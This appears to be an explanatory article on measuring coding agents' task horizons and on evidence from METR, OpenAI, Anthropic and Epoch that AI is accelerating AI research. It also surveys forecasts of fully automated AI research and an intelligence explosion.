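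Some of this increase may not come from better agents. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so delegating more monitoring would raise the average. The task lengths are also estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

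These four percentages allow a rough comparison with METR. Fitting METR's formula to them, with each band placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months, but the October horizon is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

OpenAI's researchers still seem to value the agents highly. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Their complaints were about the agents' judgement, which was also a problem in METR's tests, and about "AI slop". In interviews, researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said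 Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that METR-style horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam extrapolates METR's 80% horizon to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, and blames benchmarks that can include only tasks with a clear right answer.

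In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: that the index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the index has some merit. The extrapolation puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September, but in November METR measured a 50% horizon of about that length. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put METR's 80% horizon at about 5 hours and cut the ratio from 133 to about 27. The comparison is loose because METR's new tasks are harder than the old ones, but a good part of the largest gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements.

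Nobody outside Anthropic can test whether it is far ahead, because the company hasn't released comparable data. Naam criticizes it for this.

Impossible tasks could badly distort an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent working alone can never finish 15% of its tasks, perhaps because they need a password or a decision from a manager. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 94% of the rest. On GPT-5's curve from August 2025, that would shrink the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5. A 50% horizon would shrink much less, which is a good reason to compare companies and benchmarks at 50%.

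METR's use of contractors may explain much of the remaining gap. METR found that newcomers to a codebase took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take on code they know well, that difference could account for the entire twelvefold gap at 50%. Even so, a company that gives its agents a job that would take an experienced employee 27 hours should expect them to fail far more than half the time.

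Epoch AI has tried a more direct comparison by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the grading rubric. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

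## Why coding agents matter to forecasts of automated AI research

Much of AI research is programming. Researchers write the code that trains and tests models, start experiments, and fix them when they crash. Coding agents can therefore speed up the work that produces better coding agents, and many forecasts rest on an argument with four steps:

1. Agents take over research engineering, the programming side of AI research.
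2. Researchers get more done in the same time.
3. AI companies improve their models faster.
4. The better models make better agents, which take over more of the research.

The end point is full AI research automation, in which AI systems do all the work of building better AI. If each round of improvement goes faster than the last, the result is what forecasters call an intelligence explosion. But the argument can fail at any step. For example, agents could write all of a company's code while its researchers still wait for the same slow experiments.

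The evidence is strongest for research engineering. Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up training code. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

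That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. METR (2026), which tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

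### What faster coding does for a researcher

Suppose coding takes up a share f of a researcher's time, and agents make it s times faster. If nothing else changes, the researcher's overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If coding is half of a researcher's work and becomes ten times faster, the researcher works only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. The share of the work that agents speed up matters more than how much they speed it up. If agents made 90% of the work ten times faster, the researcher would work 5.3 times faster.

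The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of a task when it takes less effort. A researcher who once spent a day choosing which of five experiments to run may now have an agent write the code for all five.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's code output to estimate how far this goes. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half the job and the mix of work had stayed fixed, code output could not have more than doubled. Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula in which extra code can partly make up for other work:

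speed-up = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, and the result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of values. This stability is partly luck, because the result depends very little on that assumption when code output has grown about 7.4-fold.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. One such program at METR maps how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa adjusts for some of this and estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

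Anthropic's daily code output per engineer has since grown much further, to more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, according to the securities filing. Putting 45 into Kwa's model, with the same range of assumptions, gives a speed-up of 3.7 to 12 times, so code output at that level is a poor measure of how much faster the research is going.

### METR's three trials

METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

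The slowdown is out of date because the developers were using early-2025 tools. Their mistake still matters because AI companies often rely on staff surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to have raised their productivity as much as a fourfold speedup on every task would. METR (2026) also found that an earlier Anthropic survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

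METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a real speed-up, but that this kind of trial no longer gives reliable results. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. That left the study with the tasks where AI helped least, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also had agents working on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

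METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

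These results can't be combined into a trend, because the 2025 trial compared AI with no AI on everyday maintenance, while the pilot compared two models on a single task. Any gain Opus 4.6 gave over working by hand would come on top of the 1.8. But making a script faster is the kind of work that suits agents best, because the result is a number anyone can check, so the gain across a researcher's whole week could be much smaller.

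### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

Even a much faster researcher still needs computing power to train models and test ideas. To allow for this, Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, researchers who work 2.8 times faster make research as a whole only 1.8 times faster. They would have to work about 3.5 times faster to double the overall pace.

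The most detailed evidence on a company's overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results, all relative to the earlier rate:

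| Estimate | Speed of progress | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth in index scores | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Growth in index scores, with other reasonable choices of analysis | varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth in index scores, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | none given |

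The drop to 1.4 shows that the result depends on which models METR counts. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the change. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

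There is also no control group, since nobody can observe an Anthropic that stopped using Claude in October 2025. Other changes around that time could be part of the cause, such as the arrival of Mythos, a new line of larger models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found that METR's graph also fits a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no lasting change in pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

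New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower than METR's. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but finds it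 plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A doubling implies a much larger speed-up for researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

- A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. AI speeds up only the search for algorithms, so that search must go about 2 to 3 times faster for overall progress to double.
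- Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the speed-up needed may be about 10.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, considers the figure of 10 very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such reports. The figure is four times Kwa's July estimate.

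Part of this gap may be real growth, since Anthropic's code output rose steeply between the two estimates. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's models supplied the ratings behind those figures, so they are weak evidence of the exact level, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. The rest of the gap could mean that AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration, or that AI progress takes less labour than Cotra's model assumes.

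### What forecasters conclude

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows the four-step argument closely. In March 2027, a fictional company builds a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. The coder speeds up research, and by September the company has a superhuman AI researcher. The project now defines that milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

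The forecasters later pushed their dates further into the future, then moved them earlier again because of METR's assessment. In August 2026, the forecaster who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, they all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that it will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

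Their main reason is that METR's figures imply AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The 1.7 is roughly the speedup from AI if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. A forecast for the whole field therefore depends heavily on a guess about one company, based on evidence the public can't see.

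OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision a little later, by March 2028. It also says that being able to automate research doesn't mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

### Whether the loop gains speed

Suppose AI has cut the time for a given improvement in models from twelve months to six. If the improved models cut the time for the next improvement to four months, and for the one after that to under three, progress keeps accelerating. But if good ideas get harder to find, the next improvement might take seven months and the one after that eight, and the acceleration would fade even with better agents.

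Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what METR's findings imply for each link in this loop. Davidson was surprised by how much useful research labour a moderate gain in capability has produced. Recent progress also seems to have been easier than expected, partly because of gains from reinforcement learning. Davidson now thinks it much more likely than before that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow.

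The most serious objection to these forecasts is that a company with ten times as much research labour can't run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, that extra labour would hardly have helped. But a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only in much larger training runs, which faster researchers can't provide by themselves. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

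Research judgement is the other likely limit. In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", and METR has also found in tests that agents are weak on tasks that need judgement. By the formula for researchers' time, if people keep a tenth of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research labour still speeds up tenfold. Judgement would therefore prevent a big acceleration only if it were a large part of the job or came up at almost every step, but it could still prevent full automation for a long time.

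The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.
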